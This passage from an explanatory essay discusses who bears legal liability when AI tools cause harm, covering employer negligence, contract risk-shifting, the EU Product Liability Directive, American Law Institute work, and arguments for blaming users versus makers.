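An employer can also be negligent itself, by choosing an unsuitable tool, failing to test it on its own patients or clients, or leaving staff untrained. American hospitals have faced such claims since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in which a student lost his leg after staff failed to act on signs that his plaster cast was too tight. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the hospital owed the patient duties of its own, beyond providing a place for doctors to work.

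Suppose a jury assigns a radiologist 40% of the blame for a missed tumour, the hospital 30% because it never tested its AI scan reader, and the maker the remaining 30%. If the hospital employs the radiologist, it pays both their shares, or 70% of the loss. If the radiologist is an independent contractor, as many American doctors are, the hospital may owe only its own 30%.

The employer's own negligence matters most when the employee was careful. If no radiologist could have seen the error, the hospital has no employee's fault to answer for, and the patient has to show that the hospital adopted the tool carelessly or that the tool was defective. Selbst's question about the decision to adopt a tool has a practical use here. A hospital's purchasing committee can ask for error rates and run a trial over several weeks, which a doctor with a patient waiting cannot do. A hospital can also be negligent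 in how it trains its staff. The EU's AI literacy duty is modest, but a patient suing for negligence would cite a hospital's failure to meet it.

An employer that pays damages for an employee's negligence can sometimes recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his own father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers paid the father and then sued the son, and the House of Lords let them. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed to stop bringing such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

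### Contracts that move the risk

Makers and sellers often try to settle in advance, by contract, who is liable. JPMorgan, for example, leaves the customer to bear losses caused by an AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). In a contract with a hospital, a software company may cap its liability at the licence fee or require the hospital to cover any claims that patients bring against the company.

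A maker's terms bind only the people who agreed to them. A pedestrian has not accepted a carmaker's terms, and a patient has not accepted the terms of the hospital's software, so both can still sue the maker. If the hospital has promised the maker to cover such claims, that promise only determines who pays in the end.

Courts also limit what a customer can sign away. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the steering failed on a new Plymouth and the buyer's wife was hurt. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce a term in the form he had signed that limited the maker's liability to replacing faulty parts. Under the commercial code that American states have since adopted, a term that limits damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unfair, though courts disagree about whether software counts as goods. English law forbids businesses to exclude liability for death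 or injury caused by their negligence. Courts are much more likely to enforce terms between companies that limit liability for lost money, which is the kind of loss an AI agent with access to a bank account is most likely to cause.

### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, a new law makes the user's knowledge less important in Europe, at least when someone has been physically hurt. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence, and it defines software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December (corrected in May from 9 December). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a product counts as new if a software update changes it substantially.

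The explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treat AI providers as manufacturers whether their software is on a device or in the cloud. A hospital can also count as a manufacturer if it builds scan-reading software for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, so one user's knowledge does not decide it. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, what it may learn after sale and the needs of its intended users. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the recitals give the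 example of a machine's user whose concentration lapses. A driver who stops watching after an hour of faultless automated steering seems to fit that description.

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a requirement that it log its own operation. If a case is too technical to prove in the ordinary way, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The maker can rebut each presumption. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Courts judge this defence by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the maker's own engineers knew, so the maker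 faces a much stricter form of constructive knowledge than any user does.

Under Article 13, a court may reduce or remove the maker's liability if the injured person was also at fault, for example by not installing a safety update. The article sets no fixed threshold like the American 51%. But the fault of anyone else does not reduce what the maker owes the injured person. In the $1 million crash, if the car was defective, the bystander could recover the full sum from the maker even though the driver was 67% at fault. The maker could then pursue the driver under national law. The same applies to a patient when a defective scan reader misleads a careless radiologist. Contract terms can't change these rules.

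Under the Directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss, damage to reputation or discrimination. It would therefore not help a client whose lawyer cited invented cases in a court filing, or a passenger whom an airline's chatbot misled about a refund.

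Responsibility is hardest to assign when a chatbot gives wrong advice. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a reader had a severe skin reaction after leaving grated horseradish on her foot for about three hours, following a tip in an Austrian newspaper that mistakenly gave the time in hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the recitals to the EU's new Product Liability Directive, information is still not a product. A patient hurt by a chatbot's advice could argue that the defect is in the software, which, unlike a newspaper, answers questions about the patient's own symptoms. That argument looks strong for software that works as a diagnostic tool and weaker for software that only passes on general information, but no court has yet ruled on it.

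A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany has since finished too, passing its law on 8 October and publishing it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), while Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

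National laws will also differ. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), Finland does not let makers plead that a defect was undiscoverable, but most of the other countries reviewed do.

A second EU proposal, from 2022, covered liability for AI more broadly, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while the centre-right Arba Kokalari says the AI Act is enough. For now, each country's ordinary negligence law governs claims against a careless doctor or driver.

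### Work by the American Law Institute

The United States has no equivalent of the Directive, and its courts may look to the American Law Institute for guidance. The Institute began a project on AI in October 2024, led by the law professors Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan. The project aims to find principles for assigning responsibility that rest on existing tort law, according to the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* records that advisers met on 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft. The draft is a working document for the project's participants, and even a finished text would not bind any court.

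The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has consulted on a draft statement of English law that addresses, among other things, when a professional is liable for using AI or for failing to use it. The draft starts from the position that an AI system has no legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. The system therefore cannot be liable itself, and an injured person has to show that some person or company is.

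### The case for holding users responsible

The user is the only person who sees the particular case. A maker may know that its tool misses 10% of tumours, but it doesn't know that a particular patient is coughing blood. Users can often check the output easily, and many would stop checking if the maker paid for every mistake. Professionals are the most likely to stop, because their mistakes mostly hurt other people. A driver who stops watching the road may die, which is a stronger incentive than any lawsuit, but a lawyer whose software supplier paid for every invented case would have little reason to look cases up. The experiment in which people made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their performance supports this argument.

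Users also choose what to use a general tool for. A chatbot company cannot foresee every question, and if it had to pay for the harm from every careless use, it might withdraw services that help sensible users.

### The case for holding makers responsible

The maker controls the design and knows the error rates, or could measure them. It decides whether a car's driving system will run on unsuitable roads and how long the driver can look away. A design change protects every user, whereas a warning has to work on each user separately, and the experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

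The size of the maker's share affects whether it makes such changes. Suppose a flaw injures bystanders at a cost of $20 million a year, and a $3 million fix would prevent half of that. The fix is worth making. A maker that pays a third of the losses would save about $3.3 million, just enough to justify the fix, but one that pays a quarter would save only $2.5 million, less than the fix costs. If the victims were instead all drivers in states that bar them from recovering damages, the maker would save nothing. A jury that learned the maker had not made the fix might increase its share or add punitive damages, but only if a case reached trial.

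*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why blame tends to fall on the user. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human can absorb the moral and legal blame and so protect the technology. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and coolant escaped, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Misled by the light, the operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the blame fell on them.

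Elish warns about where blame lands, but her argument does not prove that the operator is innocent. It also fits harm to reputations and careers better than financial loss. Hospitals usually pay the damages for doctors they employ, and insurers pay at least some of the damages for drivers. The people who bear the most are those who lose a licence or go to prison, and injured users who cannot recover damages because of their own share of the blame.

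### Facts that favour each side

The user's responsibility is greatest when the error was visible, the check was quick and the user had time to make it. A lawyer who files an invented citation after having a week to check it has almost no excuse. The user's share of the fault also grows if they had earlier notice of the same problem, deliberately defeated a safeguard or used the tool for something its maker clearly ruled out.

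The maker's share should grow when it knew something the user could not find out, such as Ford's decision that its cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle at motorway speeds. Advertising that contradicts the warnings also counts against the maker, as does evidence that ordinary users predictably stop paying attention and that the maker had a practical way to keep them alert. In medicine, the maker may still blame the doctor under the learned intermediary doctrine, but that defence assumes that the maker told the doctor what it knew.

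Working conditions can shift fault from the user to the employer. If a hospital gives its radiologists thirty seconds a scan, or a law firm sets a target that leaves no time to read the cases, even a careful user may have no real chance to check the AI's output. A user who was told to check but not given time has a good reason to ask for a smaller share of the fault, and the schedule is evidence against whoever wrote it.
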